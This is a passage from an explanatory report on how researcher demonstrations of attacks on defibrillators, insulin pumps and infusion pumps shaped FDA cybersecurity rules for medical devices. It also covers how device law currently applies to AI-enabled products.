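# How medical device cybersecurity rules grew out of researcher demonstrations, and what they offer for governing AI

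## How medical devices are regulated and where AI fits

Medical device cybersecurity means protecting devices that contain software, such as pacemakers, insulin pumps and hospital monitors, from tampering. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees this, along with authorising medical devices and monitoring them once they are on the market. The country had almost no security rules for devices in 2008 but had a statute by 2023. Much of the pressure for the statute came from researchers who had publicly demonstrated attacks on heart implants, insulin pumps and infusion pumps.

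The resulting system includes security review before sale, lists of the software in each device, duties to fix flaws in devices already sold, and procedures for reporting those flaws. Which of these mechanisms could also govern AI models once people rely on them? The question arises first in clinics, where device law already covers some AI products, and then in other settings where an AI failure can injure someone.

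### What counts as a device

The legal definition of a medical device is broad. The FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* gives examples ranging from tongue depressors and bedpans to programmable pacemakers and closed-loop artificial pancreas systems. Under section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, an instrument, machine, implant or similar article is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. A device must not achieve its main purpose through chemical action in or on the body or by being metabolised, a condition that roughly separates devices from drugs. The statutory text on GovInfo also includes "any component, part, or accessory".

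Whether a product is a medical device therefore depends largely on its intended use, meaning its general purpose. A language model that its developer sells for drafting letters falls outside the definition. If another firm builds the same model into a product and sells it for spotting pneumonia on X-rays, that firm has very likely made a device. The product doesn't need to include hardware, because the FDA treats software that serves a medical purpose on its own as "software as a medical device". However, Congress has excluded certain health software functions from the definition, and, as the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) explains, the FDA does not expect applications for low-stakes tools such as weight logs and medication reminders.

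### Three routes to market

Congress set up the present system in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. The system applies stricter controls to riskier devices, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*. Class I devices carry the least risk, and most need no FDA review before sale. For most moderate-risk (Class II) and high-risk (Class III) devices, the manufacturer must send the FDA a premarket submission and wait for permission to sell the device.

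The most common submission is the 510(k), named after a section of the Act. It rests on what the National Academies call "substantial equivalence." The manufacturer picks a predicate, a comparable device already legally on the market, and shows that the new product is as safe and effective. This usually requires no new clinical trial. But the comparison gives the reviewer little information about hazards that nobody considered when the older device went on sale.

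Some products have no predicate because nothing like them exists. If the risk is low to moderate, the manufacturer can make a De Novo request and must show that suitable controls can keep the new type of device reasonably safe and effective. A successful request creates a new classification, and later manufacturers can use the device as a predicate.

Premarket approval (PMA) is the most demanding route and applies to most Class III devices. The manufacturer must supply evidence, often from clinical trials, that the device itself is safe and effective, not just similar to an older product. The FDA calls a 510(k) device "cleared" and a PMA device "approved", while "authorised" covers all three routes. Journalists often miss the distinction between "cleared" and "approved".

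### Statute, regulation and guidance

Statutes and regulations on medical devices bind everyone they cover, but FDA guidance is only a recommendation. Congress passes the statutes. The FDA writes the regulations under powers that a statute gives it, normally after publishing a proposal and taking public comments. A manufacturer may depart from guidance as long as its product still satisfies the statutes and regulations.

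Cybersecurity has both binding rules and nonbinding guidance. The FDA's *Cybersecurity* page lists guidance from December 2016 on handling vulnerabilities in marketed devices, and guidance on the security content of premarket submissions, last revised in June 2025. Both documents make recommendations, while Section 524B of the Act, in force since 29 March 2023, requires security evidence for connected devices. The guidance still matters in practice because the FDA also decides on submissions, and a firm that departs from the recommendations has to persuade its reviewers some other way.

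The FDA also publishes papers that have no force at all, including much of its output on generative AI (models that produce new text, images or other content). An executive summary on generative AI devices, for instance, opens with a disclaimer that the text is for discussion and is neither draft nor final guidance.

### After a device goes on sale

Manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" such as hospitals must report certain adverse events to the FDA. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report after learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to contribute to one if it happened again. Clinicians, patients and carers can report voluntarily through the MedWatch programme.

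The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), which the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* page links to alongside the databases of recalls and authorisations. MAUDE is useful for spotting problems, but dividing the number of reports by the number of devices in use does not give a failure rate, because a report does not establish that the device caused the harm and nobody knows how many events go unreported.

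If a marketed device proves faulty, the manufacturer may have to recall it. A recall can be a removal, in which the firm takes the product away, or a correction, in which it repairs, adjusts or relabels the product where it is. A software update can count as a correction. The FDA grades recalls by danger, and Class I is the most serious grade, even though Class I devices are the least risky.

Most recalls are voluntary, but the FDA can order one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compared six arrangements for governing AI and rated the FDA's accountability "strong", partly because the agency can issue recalls, require labelling changes and withdraw a marketing authorisation. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's judgement, and the FDA's rating applies to a regime that has so far dealt mostly with narrow models whose performance reviewers can still assess.

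Adverse event reporting depends on someone noticing that a patient was harmed or that a device malfunctioned, and connecting the two. A security flaw that nobody has exploited yet may cause no harm or malfunction for anyone to notice.

### Why security differs from ordinary safety

In September 2022 the FDA warned users of Medtronic's MiniMed 600 series insulin pumps about a problem in how the pump communicates wirelessly with its other parts, such as a glucose sensor and a blood glucose meter. Someone nearby could gain access while the pump was pairing with one of those parts. The pump might then deliver too much or too little insulin.

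The weakness in the communication protocol is a vulnerability. An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of it, and a vulnerability can exist for years without one. A patch is a change to the product's code that removes or reduces the vulnerability. Manufacturers have other remedies, such as the "Urgent Medical Device Correction" Medtronic sent out with actions for users to take. A patch cannot fix every flaw. In 2021, Fresenius Kabi found that about 1,200 of its infusion pumps would need hardware changes.

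Ordinary safety engineering relies on failure rates. Suppose 3,000 identical pumps run for a year and none develops a certain fault. If faults occur randomly and independently, and next year resembles this one, a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials) puts the yearly rate of that fault below about one in a thousand, with 95% confidence. The same result from 10,000 pumps would give a tighter bound.

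Neither assumption holds when there is an adversary. Faults are no longer independent, because an exploit that works on one pump will probably work on every pump of that model with the same software. A spare pump is good protection against a worn-out motor, but it may have the same vulnerability. Next year also may not resemble this one, because the attacker chooses when to attack, which device to target and how to make it fail. The chance of an attack depends on who has found the vulnerability and what they want, and 3,000 pump-years without an incident provide very little information about either.

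For the security warnings it lists, the FDA knows of no patient injuries or deaths from cybersecurity incidents, and of no device in clinical use that anyone has purposely targeted. But it warns that the flaws could lead to harm if nobody patches or otherwise mitigates them. The lack of known harm is decent evidence that attackers haven't tried to cause it so far, but only weak evidence that they couldn't.

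Log4j is a software library for keeping activity logs, used in a very large number of products, including some medical devices. When the FDA issued an alert about a flaw in Log4j in December 2021, attackers were already exploiting it across many industries, though the agency knew of no confirmed adverse events involving devices. To tell whether a device contained the flaw, its maker had to know which software components were in it, because the device's service history would not have shown this.

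### AI-enabled devices

An AI-enabled device is a medical device in which a trained model performs part of the medical function. Developers fit the model's internal numbers to a large set of examples, such as X-rays labelled by radiologists, instead of writing its rules by hand.

According to the vendor IntuitionLabs, the FDA's public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, and the most recent decision on it dated from 29 June. The true number of devices is probably higher, because the FDA finds them by searching public authorisation summaries for AI-related terms and cautions that the list is not comprehensive.

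Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,230 of the entries in radiology, about three quarters, followed by 154 in cardiovascular medicine and 76 in neurology. By the same count, authorisations rose from six in 2015 to 335 in 2025. A July 2026 study, covered in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, found that the growth was concentrated in image-rich specialties, with little in many others that account for much of American clinical practice.

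Typical AI devices mark suspected tumours on a scan, measure structures in an image, or alert a clinician to a finding that may be urgent. Singh and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations in *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices*. They found that quantitative image analysis was the most common application, though its share had recently declined. More than 100 devices used AI to generate data. None involved a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots.

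Nearly all of these products came through the 510(k) route: 1,553, against 40 by De Novo and 21 by PMA, on Mesko's figures. Authorisation therefore usually means that the FDA accepted a comparison with an earlier device, and seldom that anyone has shown that patients do better. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and the medical literature for every AI device cleared by 5 December 2025, and could link only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered prospective trial. Three had been tested on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The search found little public evidence about the other devices' effect on patients, but it would miss tests that manufacturers never registered or published, so some of those devices may have been tested.

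Harrison.ai, an Australian company, asked the FDA to partially exempt radiology AI software from 510(k) review if the manufacturer already had a related device cleared. In exchange, manufacturers would maintain disclosure, user training and monitoring after sale. The FDA refused in a final order of 17 September 2026, according to *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* (康, 2026), a report for a Taiwanese news outlet. Four kinds of radiology AI software still need 510(k) review, because the agency concluded that neither the petition nor the public comments had shown it to be unnecessary. For now, monitoring after sale supplements that review but does not replace it.

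Regulators have mostly applied medical device law to AI models that resemble a fixed image classifier. Such a model takes one kind of input, such as a chest X-ray, and returns one of a few possible answers, such as "nodule" or "no nodule", perhaps with a score. Its internal numbers stay the same until the manufacturer changes them. Testers can run it on thousands of images with known answers and count the errors.

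A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which developers build many products. The device maker may have trained the model itself or bought access from another firm, in which case a supplier's model shapes part of the device's behaviour. The finished product may differ a little or a lot from a classifier, depending on what the maker allows it to produce. In September 2026 the FDA cleared DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which is built on a foundation model and detects and localises suspected abnormalities, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, described it as reportedly among the first of its kind. For the radiologist, it does much the same job as older detection software, and it does not hold conversations.

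By Mesko's account, the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI or runs on a large language model as of September 2026. The 100 or so devices that "generate data" belong to a broader category, which includes software that produces a cleaner image from a noisy scan. In November Harrison.ai announced, in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), that its software for drafting radiology reports had received the designation, which brings closer contact with FDA reviewers and priority review but does not permit the company to sell the product.

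The FDA has not settled how it will judge generative AI devices. In a 2026 discussion paper, it said these devices may carry risks that older software and AI devices do not, and asked for views on foundation models and on agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Patients, providers and manufacturers sent hundreds of comments. Reuter (2026) surveyed them in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* on 3 November, when the FDA had not yet issued its policy.

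## Attacks on heart implants and insulin pumps, and the first guidance (2008–2014)

### The 2005 guidance on viruses and worms

The FDA addressed device cybersecurity before anyone publicly attacked an implant. Manufacturers were connecting more of their products to computer networks, and many of those products ran off-the-shelf software, meaning general commercial software the manufacturer had bought. Viruses and worms could therefore infect them much as they infected office computers. On 14 January 2005 the agency issued final guidance, *Cybersecurity for Networked Medical Devices Containing Off-the-Shelf (OTS) Software*. The FDA warned in the guidance that such vulnerabilities could threaten the safe and effective operation of networked devices, and that dealing with them would typically take continuing maintenance. In a separate notice, it advised users to keep firewalls and antivirus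 software current and to validate every patch before installing it.

A worm spreads to whatever it can reach, so it can infect a medical device even if its author didn't know the device was on the network. An attacker who studies one type of device to take control of it is a different threat, and in 2005 there was little public evidence on whether anyone could do this to a real implant.

### The 2008 defibrillator study

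An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) sits under the skin below the collarbone, monitors the heart and delivers a shock if the rhythm becomes dangerous. Clinicians adjust it by radio with an external computer called a programmer, so the patient doesn't need surgery each time. In *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (2008), Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues tested whether an unauthorised person could also adjust an ICD by radio. Most of the team were computer scientists and engineers, but one was a practising cardiologist who had chaired the FDA's advisory panel on circulatory devices.

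The researchers tested one model of defibrillator, a Medtronic Maximo that had been on the US market since 2003. They captured the radio traffic between the defibrillator and its programmer with an oscilloscope, which records electrical signals. They then used a software radio, a general-purpose radio controlled by a computer program, first to listen and later to transmit. The device was never in a patient during the tests, and the patient records on it were fictitious.

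The team considered three kinds of adversary. One has got hold of a commercial programmer, and the team found no technical mechanism that restricted the programmers it tested to authorised staff. Another only eavesdrops. The most capable adversary transmits with a software radio and needs no programmer at all. The team's successful attacks were as follows:

| Attack | With a commercial programmer | By eavesdropping | With a transmitting software radio |
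|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the ICD and learn its model and serial number | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the patient's name, history and live heart data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change settings or turn off therapies | Yes | No | Yes |
| Command a shock | Yes | No | Yes |

All the active attacks with the software radio were replays, in which the team recorded transmissions from the programmer and sent them again. Individual attempts often failed. After 24 attempts, the team confirmed that every therapy it had enabled was now off, which left the ICD unable to respond to a dangerous rhythm. To measure shocks safely, the researchers connected a resistor to the ICD. At least three of 30 attempts produced a shock, averaging 137.7 volts, compared with 138.4 volts when the programmer gave the command.

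A physician may use the shock command after implanting an ICD to set off ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening rhythm, and check that the device stops it. The programmer's software made it hard to send this command by accident while the ICD's therapies were off. But the ICD itself did not check whether they were on, and the replayed command worked with all automatic therapies disabled. Halperin and colleagues concluded that an implant should not rely on external equipment to enforce its safety rules, because an attacker can bypass that equipment.

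The ICD and programmer did not encrypt their messages, so anyone in range could read them. The ICD also did not check that commands came from a permitted source, a basic safeguard called authentication. Encryption alone would have protected the patient's name but might not have stopped the replays, since an attacker can resend a message without being able to read it.

The team carried out the attacks from a few centimetres away and did not try to extend the range. It noted that newer implants were moving to longer-range radio, which would remove some of the protection that distance had given. The team also found signs that an attacker could drain the ICD's battery by keeping it transmitting, but did not measure the power used.

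### Security without locking out the emergency room

The obvious remedy is to make the ICD refuse commands from anyone without a secret key, but this could prevent urgent treatment if a patient arrives unconscious at a hospital that has never treated them and doesn't have the key. Encryption and authentication also drain the implant's battery, and patients need surgery to replace an exhausted implant.

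Halperin and colleagues built prototypes of three defences that draw nothing from the implant's battery. Each harvests energy from an incoming radio signal:

- **Notification.** A small sounder alerts the patient whenever someone communicates with the device. It does not block anyone, so it leaves emergency access open. The team buried the prototype under a centimetre of bacon, with ground beef beneath it, to imitate a human chest, and could easily hear it from a metre away.
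- **Authentication.** The device sends the programmer a challenge that only a programmer holding the right key can answer. The main radio stays off until the answer proves correct, which also stops strangers from draining the battery with repeated requests.
- **Key exchange by sound.** The implant generates a fresh key and sends it as a sound wave through the body. A microphone touching the skin picks it up, while one held away from the body received too little sound for the team's meter to measure. The patient can hear and feel the exchange happening.

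None of the prototypes went into a real ICD, and the authentication test used a simplified version of the protocol. The design also did not settle who would hold the keys, and the team called key management an important open problem. If every hospital, clinic and ambulance needs programmers that share a master secret, somebody may eventually steal it.

The researchers deliberately left out details that would have let a reader use the paper as a guide to attacking ICDs. They also departed from normal practice in their field by describing no scenarios in which an attacker harms a patient. For every vulnerability, they proposed a fix or a technical direction. They gave patients' wellbeing as the reason for this approach, and said they knew of no implant patient who had ever been harmed by a malicious attack. They said they wanted to deal with the risks before implants became more complex.

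### Jay Radcliffe's own insulin pump

The next attack to draw wide attention came in 2011. Jerome (Jay) Radcliffe, a security researcher with diabetes, wore an insulin pump and a continuous glucose monitor, which displays blood sugar readings from a sensor on the body. On 4 August he presented his work on both devices at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. *Insulin pumps, monitors vulnerable to hacking* (Robertson, 2011), an Associated Press article, reports that Radcliffe could send commands to the pump from an unauthorised transmitter and make the monitor display old readings. A patient who did not notice that the readings were old might take the wrong amount of insulin.

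Radcliffe showed part of this on stage, where he sent wireless commands to his pump and disabled it, according to Kaplan (2011) in *Insulin pumps can be hacked*. He needed the pump's serial number, and gave the range as about 150 feet. Robertson reported "a couple hundred feet" for the pump and up to half a mile for the monitor, given a powerful enough antenna. These distances were Radcliffe's estimates, and he did not publicly demonstrate an attack from half a mile away.

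The pump had the same weakness as the defibrillator. It obeyed commands from any source, without encryption or a password, as Rashid (2011) reported in *Black Hat Hacker Says Insulin Pump Maker Medtronic Belittles Security Flaw*.

Hanselman (2011), *Hackers can kill Diabetics with Insulin Pumps from a half mile away*, accused journalists of scaring patients. Hanselman, a software developer who had worn a pump for 11 years, pointed out that the abstract for Radcliffe's talk included the words "I have not accomplished my mission", and that many users never turn on the pump's remote control feature. Radcliffe replied by email that he had suspended the pump and changed its settings on stage. The abstract probably described an earlier stage of the work, so it is weak evidence against a demonstration that an audience watched. Hanselman's criticism of the headlines was stronger, because several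 went well beyond what Radcliffe had shown.

Radcliffe at first kept the manufacturer's name secret. On 25 August he named Medtronic and four pump models, saying the company had ignored his attempts to contact it. Robertson (2011), in *Insulin pump maker identified after hacking talk*, reported that the Department of Homeland Security had examined the research and helped with an introduction. A Medtronic employee had attended the talk and, according to Rashid, received the slides and detailed information but did not answer a follow-up email. The company would not discuss its dealings with Radcliffe. It said that deliberate tampering was extremely unlikely and that users could protect themselves by turning off the wireless function. Radcliffe replied that nobody could turn off the function he had used.

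It isn't clear that Medtronic had much warning before the talk. Robertson had earlier reported that Radcliffe planned to notify manufacturers afterwards, but three weeks after that article, Radcliffe said he had worked with the company first. At the time, researchers had no established way to report such a flaw, such as the coordinated disclosure procedures available today.

The Advanced Medical Technology Association, an industry group, argued that patients faced a greater danger from not monitoring their diabetes than from hackers. This was sensible advice for patients, and Radcliffe also told Medtronic's customers to keep using their pumps, though he switched to another brand. But it was a much weaker argument against building authentication into the next model.

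### Barnaby Jack's longer-range attacks

Radcliffe's attack required the pump's serial number, an obstacle that Barnaby Jack, a researcher at the security company McAfee, removed within three months. CSO Online's *Lethal medical device hack taken to next level* (2011) is an eyewitness account of his demonstration in Las Vegas that October. Jack obtained the pump's identification number over the air within seconds, then made the pump deliver its maximum single dose of 25 units. The demonstration used a test bench and blue food colouring in place of insulin, but that much insulin could have killed a patient.

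Days later, at a conference in Miami, Jack took control of a Medtronic pump using software and an antenna that worked at up to 300 feet (Goodin, 2011, *Insulin pump hack delivers fatal dosage over the air*). He told reporters that he could also make a pump empty its reservoir of about 300 units. The Washington Times (2011) reported that he did not release the software or disclose the flaw. In 2012 he repeated the attack in San Francisco on a pump strapped to a mannequin (American College of Cardiology, 2012, *Hack Attacks*).

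Li, Raghunathan and Jha (2011), in *Hijacking an insulin pump*, reported laboratory attacks on a popular diabetes system. Together with the live demonstrations at conferences, these results made it hard to maintain that insulin pumps were secure, although they did not show that anyone wanted to attack a patient.

Jack gave less public evidence for his attacks on heart implants. In October 2012, by then at the security company IOActive, he told a conference in Melbourne that he could deliver 830-volt shocks from about 30 feet away. The Register (2012) reported that delegates saw a video, not a live attack. Jack declined to release the video because it might identify the manufacturer, according to iTnews' *Hacked terminals capable of causing pacemaker deaths*. He also said that malicious software could spread from one implant to another and cause "mass murder". He called this "100 percent possible",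 but the press accounts don't describe him demonstrating it.

Some reports also confused pacemakers with ICDs. The iTnews article described Jack making a pacemaker deliver a shock, but he explained in IOActive's *Broken Hearts* (2013) that pacemakers, unlike ICDs, cannot deliver high-voltage shocks. He credited the 2008 study with drawing him into the field, but thought its main limitation was the short range of the technology at the time. The FDA began approving fully wireless heart implants in 2006, and Jack said he could communicate reliably with one newer ICD from about 50 feet using an unmodified antenna.

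Jack was due to present this research at Black Hat in the summer of 2013 but died the week before, according to CIO's *Top hacker dies days before scheduled Black Hat talk*. SecurityWeek reported that the organisers left his hour vacant. His claims about long-range attacks on heart implants were plausible, given what Halperin and colleagues had shown at close range, but he never published evidence that would have let others check them.

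### Congress asks for a review

On 15 August 2011, eleven days after Radcliffe's talk, Representatives Anna Eshoo and Edward Markey sent a written request to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. Markey's office said the pump demonstration had partly prompted the request, according to *Lawmakers spooked by insulin pump hack* (Nafziger, 2011).

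The letter asked how the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the use of radio, was overseeing wireless medical devices, according to Health Imaging's *Reps request report on FCC oversight of wireless devices*. By the time GAO finished its review, the main subject had shifted to the FDA's handling of security, and Representative Donna Edwards had joined the request.

GAO's *Medical Devices* (GAO-12-816), released publicly on 27 September 2012, examined how the FDA had reviewed two devices, a defibrillator and an insulin pump, before researchers successfully attacked them. For each device, it looked at the most recent relevant supplement, which is an application to change a device that already has premarket approval. In 2001 the FDA had reviewed software for the defibrillator's programmer and wand (the part clinicians hold over the implant), and in 2006 it had reviewed a change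 that let the pump accept glucose sensor data.

GAO selected eight areas of security control from national guidelines and international standards and turned them into a questionnaire for the FDA. It then compared the FDA's answers with its review memos and the manufacturers' documents. In each area, the auditors distinguished unintentional threats, such as defective software or radio interference, from intentional ones, such as unauthorised access.

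The FDA had considered unintentional threats in four of eight areas: software testing, risk assessment, access control and contingency planning. The other four were risk management, patch and vulnerability management, technical audit and incident response. It had not considered intentional threats in any of the eight.

The entry for access control helps explain how the defibrillator passed. FDA officials told GAO that the manufacturer had addressed access by requiring clinicians to use the implant, wand and programmer together, with the wand held within inches of the patient. This is a reasonable safeguard against accidental changes to settings, but Halperin and colleagues defeated it with a software radio that replaced both the wand and the programmer.

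Officials said they concentrated on the risks they considered most likely to harm patients, which were clinical ones such as heart failure. They compared a hacked device to a scalpel, which the FDA reviews for its intended use in surgery but cannot prevent someone from using as a weapon. They had not thought deliberate attacks reasonable or likely in 2001 and 2006, but they acknowledged that the researchers' demonstrations supported the possibility.

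The comparison with a scalpel is flawed because a manufacturer can design a pump to reject commands from strangers but can't design a scalpel to cut only patients who need surgery. The officials had a stronger argument about timing, since both reviews came before the 2008 study. The 2005 guidance covered networked devices with off-the-shelf software, which is a different problem from a stranger sending radio commands to a pump.

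That defence does not cover the third review that GAO looked at. To show that its practice had improved, the FDA supplied documents from its 2012 review of a defibrillator application. The FDA had checked testing more thoroughly and had added risk management to the areas it considered. But GAO still found no consideration of intentional threats, four years after researchers had commanded a shock from an ICD. GAO acknowledged that three devices are too few to represent all FDA reviews, but finding the same omission in all three fits the officials' description of their approach.

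GAO also reported that experts disagreed about the drawbacks of encryption. Several warned that it would drain batteries faster, so patients would need replacement surgery sooner. Two security researchers thought that newer technology had reduced the energy encryption required, and other experts said manufacturers were avoiding it partly because of the expense.

### Why adverse event reports missed security problems

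If reviewers missed a vulnerability, the FDA's monitoring of marketed devices might have caught it. GAO doubted this, partly because MAUDE, the adverse event database, relies on someone recognising a problem. The FDA identified ten codes that someone filing a report could use to indicate a security problem. By April 2012, a search using these codes had found no such problem in any active implantable device.

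The empty result was not very reassuring. GAO gave the example of a clinician who reports a patient's chest pain and faster heart rate but doesn't mention that someone recently reprogrammed the implant, because that detail seems irrelevant. Even a thorough report might not show whether someone caused a malfunction maliciously, and evidence becomes harder to obtain over time.

Manufacturers' annual reports were another possible source of warnings, because firms with approved devices had to tell the FDA about defects identified in scientific literature that they knew of or reasonably should have known of. GAO checked the reports for the two devices that researchers had attacked. The defibrillator's reports cited publications on electromagnetic interference but not the 2008 study. The pump's reports didn't include any potential security problems either, although academics had attacked it in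 2010. So busy clinicians who didn't know what to look for were not the only reason these problems went unreported.

The FDA planned to replace MAUDE with a system that had better search functions. GAO noted that the new system would not solve the problem, because it would still collect reports of deaths and serious injuries and depend on someone to submit them.

### The first premarket guidance

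GAO recommended that the FDA produce a plan, with a timetable, to consider intentional threats in premarket review, make better use of other agencies' expertise and monitor devices after sale. The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, agreed. In the Star Tribune's *FDA told to act on wireless hacks* (2012), Radcliffe called the report "a really good start" and said Medtronic had since made "great strides", including putting someone in charge of privacy and security across its products.

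By then, the FDA was under pressure from several sources. A federal advisory board had made recommendations on device security in March 2012, and the Department of Homeland Security had issued a bulletin on the subject that May. In early 2013, researchers at the security company Cylance found critical vulnerabilities in two medical management platforms. The FDA and Homeland Security pressed the vendor to fix the affected system, according to iTnews' *Hacking humans*. The demonstrations prompted the letter to GAO and changed what FDA officials considered possible, but they were not the only cause of what followed.

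In June 2013 the FDA published draft guidance on the cybersecurity information that manufacturers should include in premarket submissions. It also issued a safety communication on how to report a suspected cybersecurity event. GAO later marked its recommendation as implemented, citing both documents and an agreement with a health industry group to share information about vulnerabilities.

The final version, issued in October 2014, recommended that manufacturers analyse both intentional and unintentional cybersecurity risks, justify their choice of controls and describe how they would supply software updates. It advised limiting access to trusted users, but also warned against security controls that would unreasonably hinder access in an emergency, a problem Halperin and colleagues had raised in 2008.

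According to Innolitics' *2022 Draft FDA Guidance* (2022), the document was only seven pages long, compared with 45 for the FDA's 2022 draft. It was also nonbinding, unlike today's premarket requirements for connected devices, and it covered products on their way to market, not devices that patients were already using.

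## From infusion pump warnings to a statute (2015–2023)

### Billy Rios and the Hospira pumps

The FDA next turned its attention to flaws in infusion pumps that hospitals already used. An infusion pump delivers drugs or fluids into a patient's bloodstream at a set rate. Many hospital pumps store a drug library, a file of dose limits that helps catch programming mistakes. They receive this file over the hospital's network, so someone with access to the network may be able to reach the pump without going near the patient.

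Billy Rios, an independent security researcher, found that Hospira's LifeCare PCA pump did not properly check who was sending it instructions or whether the data was genuine, so anyone on the hospital's network could replace the drug library and change the dose limits. Rios reported the problem to ICS-CERT, the Department of Homeland Security team that handled flaws in industrial and medical equipment. In May 2015, RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, wrote that he had done this more than a year earlier and that ICS-CERT said it had since been working with Hospira on a fix.

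Rios remembered that year differently. According to *Security researcher claims he can hack into IV drug pumps* (Vanian, 2015), he wrote that the authorities had ignored him until a second researcher published similar findings and the FDA issued an advisory. Both accounts could be true, since a researcher who reports a flaw may not know about talks between the agency and the manufacturer. But if Rios was right about the sequence, publication did more than his private report to prompt the warning. He also said that several Hospira pumps would accept any update to their built-in software without checking where it came from. Like the defibrillator and the insulin pumps, they lacked authentication.

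On 31 July 2015 the FDA "strongly encouraged" hospitals to stop using another Hospira pump, the Symbiq, because an attacker on the hospital's network could take control of it and change the dose. The FDA had never before advised against using a device because of a security vulnerability, according to *FDA warns of security flaw in Hospira infusion pumps* (Finkle, 2015). Neither the FDA nor Homeland Security knew of any such attack on a patient.

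The FDA could easily give this advice because Hospira was already retiring the Symbiq. Hospira had announced the retirement in May 2013 and planned to have the pump off the market by December 2015, as Thibault (2015) pointed out in *Medical Device Makers Have No More Cybersecurity Excuses*. Hospira therefore lost few future sales, and hospitals had to find a replacement anyway. When the FDA issued advice on two other Hospira models in May 2015, it did not tell hospitals to stop using them.

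The FDA suggested that hospitals disconnect the Symbiq from their networks in the meantime, but warned that staff would then have to update each drug library by hand, which was laborious and prone to error. *Class 1 Recall* (Payne, 2015) reposts the FDA's notice, although the notice itself does not mention a recall. The episode showed that the FDA would advise against using a device before anyone was hurt, but it is much weaker evidence of what the agency would do about a pump that hospitals could not easily replace.

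### MedSec, Muddy Waters and St. Jude Medical

A year later, the security company MedSec published its findings without going through the manufacturer or the authorities. *St. Jude Medical Could Have a Major Cybersecurity Problem* (Newmarker, 2016) reports that MedSec had assessed pacemakers and defibrillators from the major manufacturers, and that its researchers said they were stunned by the lack of security in St. Jude Medical's devices. MedSec took the findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm known for short selling. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, then profit if they can buy them back at a lower price.

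On 25 August 2016, Muddy Waters published a report on St. Jude and disclosed that it had bet against the company. Muddy Waters and MedSec claimed, among other things, that an attacker could crash St. Jude's implants and quickly drain their batteries. St. Jude's shares fell by as much as 10% that day. According to MD+DI's *St. Jude Medical Strikes Back*, MedSec was reportedly due a payment from the trade, and St. Jude had no prior notice of the findings.

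Researchers at the University of Michigan, led by Kevin Fu, who co-wrote the 2008 defibrillator study, soon questioned the evidence. They produced the same error messages that MedSec had presented as proof of an attack, but without any security problem. Fu compared MedSec's reasoning to blaming hackers for a computer fault when the keyboard was unplugged. He called the report inconclusive, not false, according to *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say* (Pressman, 2016). St. Jude said the firms had tested outdated software. On 7 September it sued them for spreading false information to lower its share price, as reported in Fortune's *Medical Supplier St. Jude Is Suing Short Seller Muddy Waters* (2016).

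Muddy Waters' lawyers then hired the security consultancy Bishop Fox, which assembled a team of outside experts to check MedSec's work. Matthew Green, a cryptographer on the team, later described the tests in *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical*. MedSec had altered the software on a Merlin@home, a bedside monitor that collects data from a patient's implant and sends it to the clinic. The team watched MedSec use the monitor to send commands to a defibrillator, and confirmed with a meter that the defibrillator delivered shocks. The attack didn't require anyone to touch or come close to the implant first, and the team then repeated it on a second monitor from several feet away.

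St. Jude's defibrillator lacked two safeguards. First, it did not require a clinician to hold a wand over the patient's chest before it would accept dangerous commands. Other manufacturers often require this because it keeps the implant accessible in an emergency but blocks commands from a stranger across the room. Second, it had no strong cryptographic check that commands came from a genuine programming device. The monitor was never supposed to deliver shocks, but the implant would accept shock commands from it if someone changed the monitor's software.

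Bishop Fox paid Green for a few days' work, so he was not a disinterested witness. But his team's result doesn't contradict Fu's, because the Michigan researchers disputed the evidence for a crash, while Green's team confirmed that an attacker could command a shock. Green also stressed that a mass attack through hacked monitors was hypothetical, because MedSec had not claimed to know how to break into them remotely.

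On 9 January 2017 the FDA and Homeland Security confirmed that St. Jude's Merlin@home monitor and the company's server did not verify each other's identity, so a highly skilled attacker might have been able to intercept or influence their communications. St. Jude released a patch the same day. *St. Jude Merlin@home Transmitter Vulnerability (Update A)* (CISA, 2017) credits MedSec with discovering the flaw and notes that St. Jude had validated it. *FDA, DHS Find Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in St. Jude Heart Devices* (Mezher, 2017) reports that the FDA told patients to keep using their monitors because the health benefits outweighed the risk. MedSec's chief executive said that serious flaws remained.

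In August 2017 the FDA announced an update for St. Jude's pacemakers, which the company's new owner, Abbott, carried out as a recall. SecurityWeek's *St. Jude Medical Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers Over Security Vulnerabilities* listed three flaws that the update addressed. A nearby attacker could bypass the pacemaker's authentication or drain its battery by repeatedly waking its radio, and some models sent patient information unencrypted. The battery flaw supported MedSec's original claim about battery drain, at least for pacemakers. Neither government advisory described the crash that Fu's team had questioned.

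The FDA finalised its guidance on flaws in marketed devices in December 2016, during the dispute. A spokesperson soon cited it to say that St. Jude was handling the remaining vulnerabilities acceptably. The FDA had published a draft in January 2016, seven months before Muddy Waters released its report, so MedSec did not prompt the guidance.

### Should researchers profit from disclosure?

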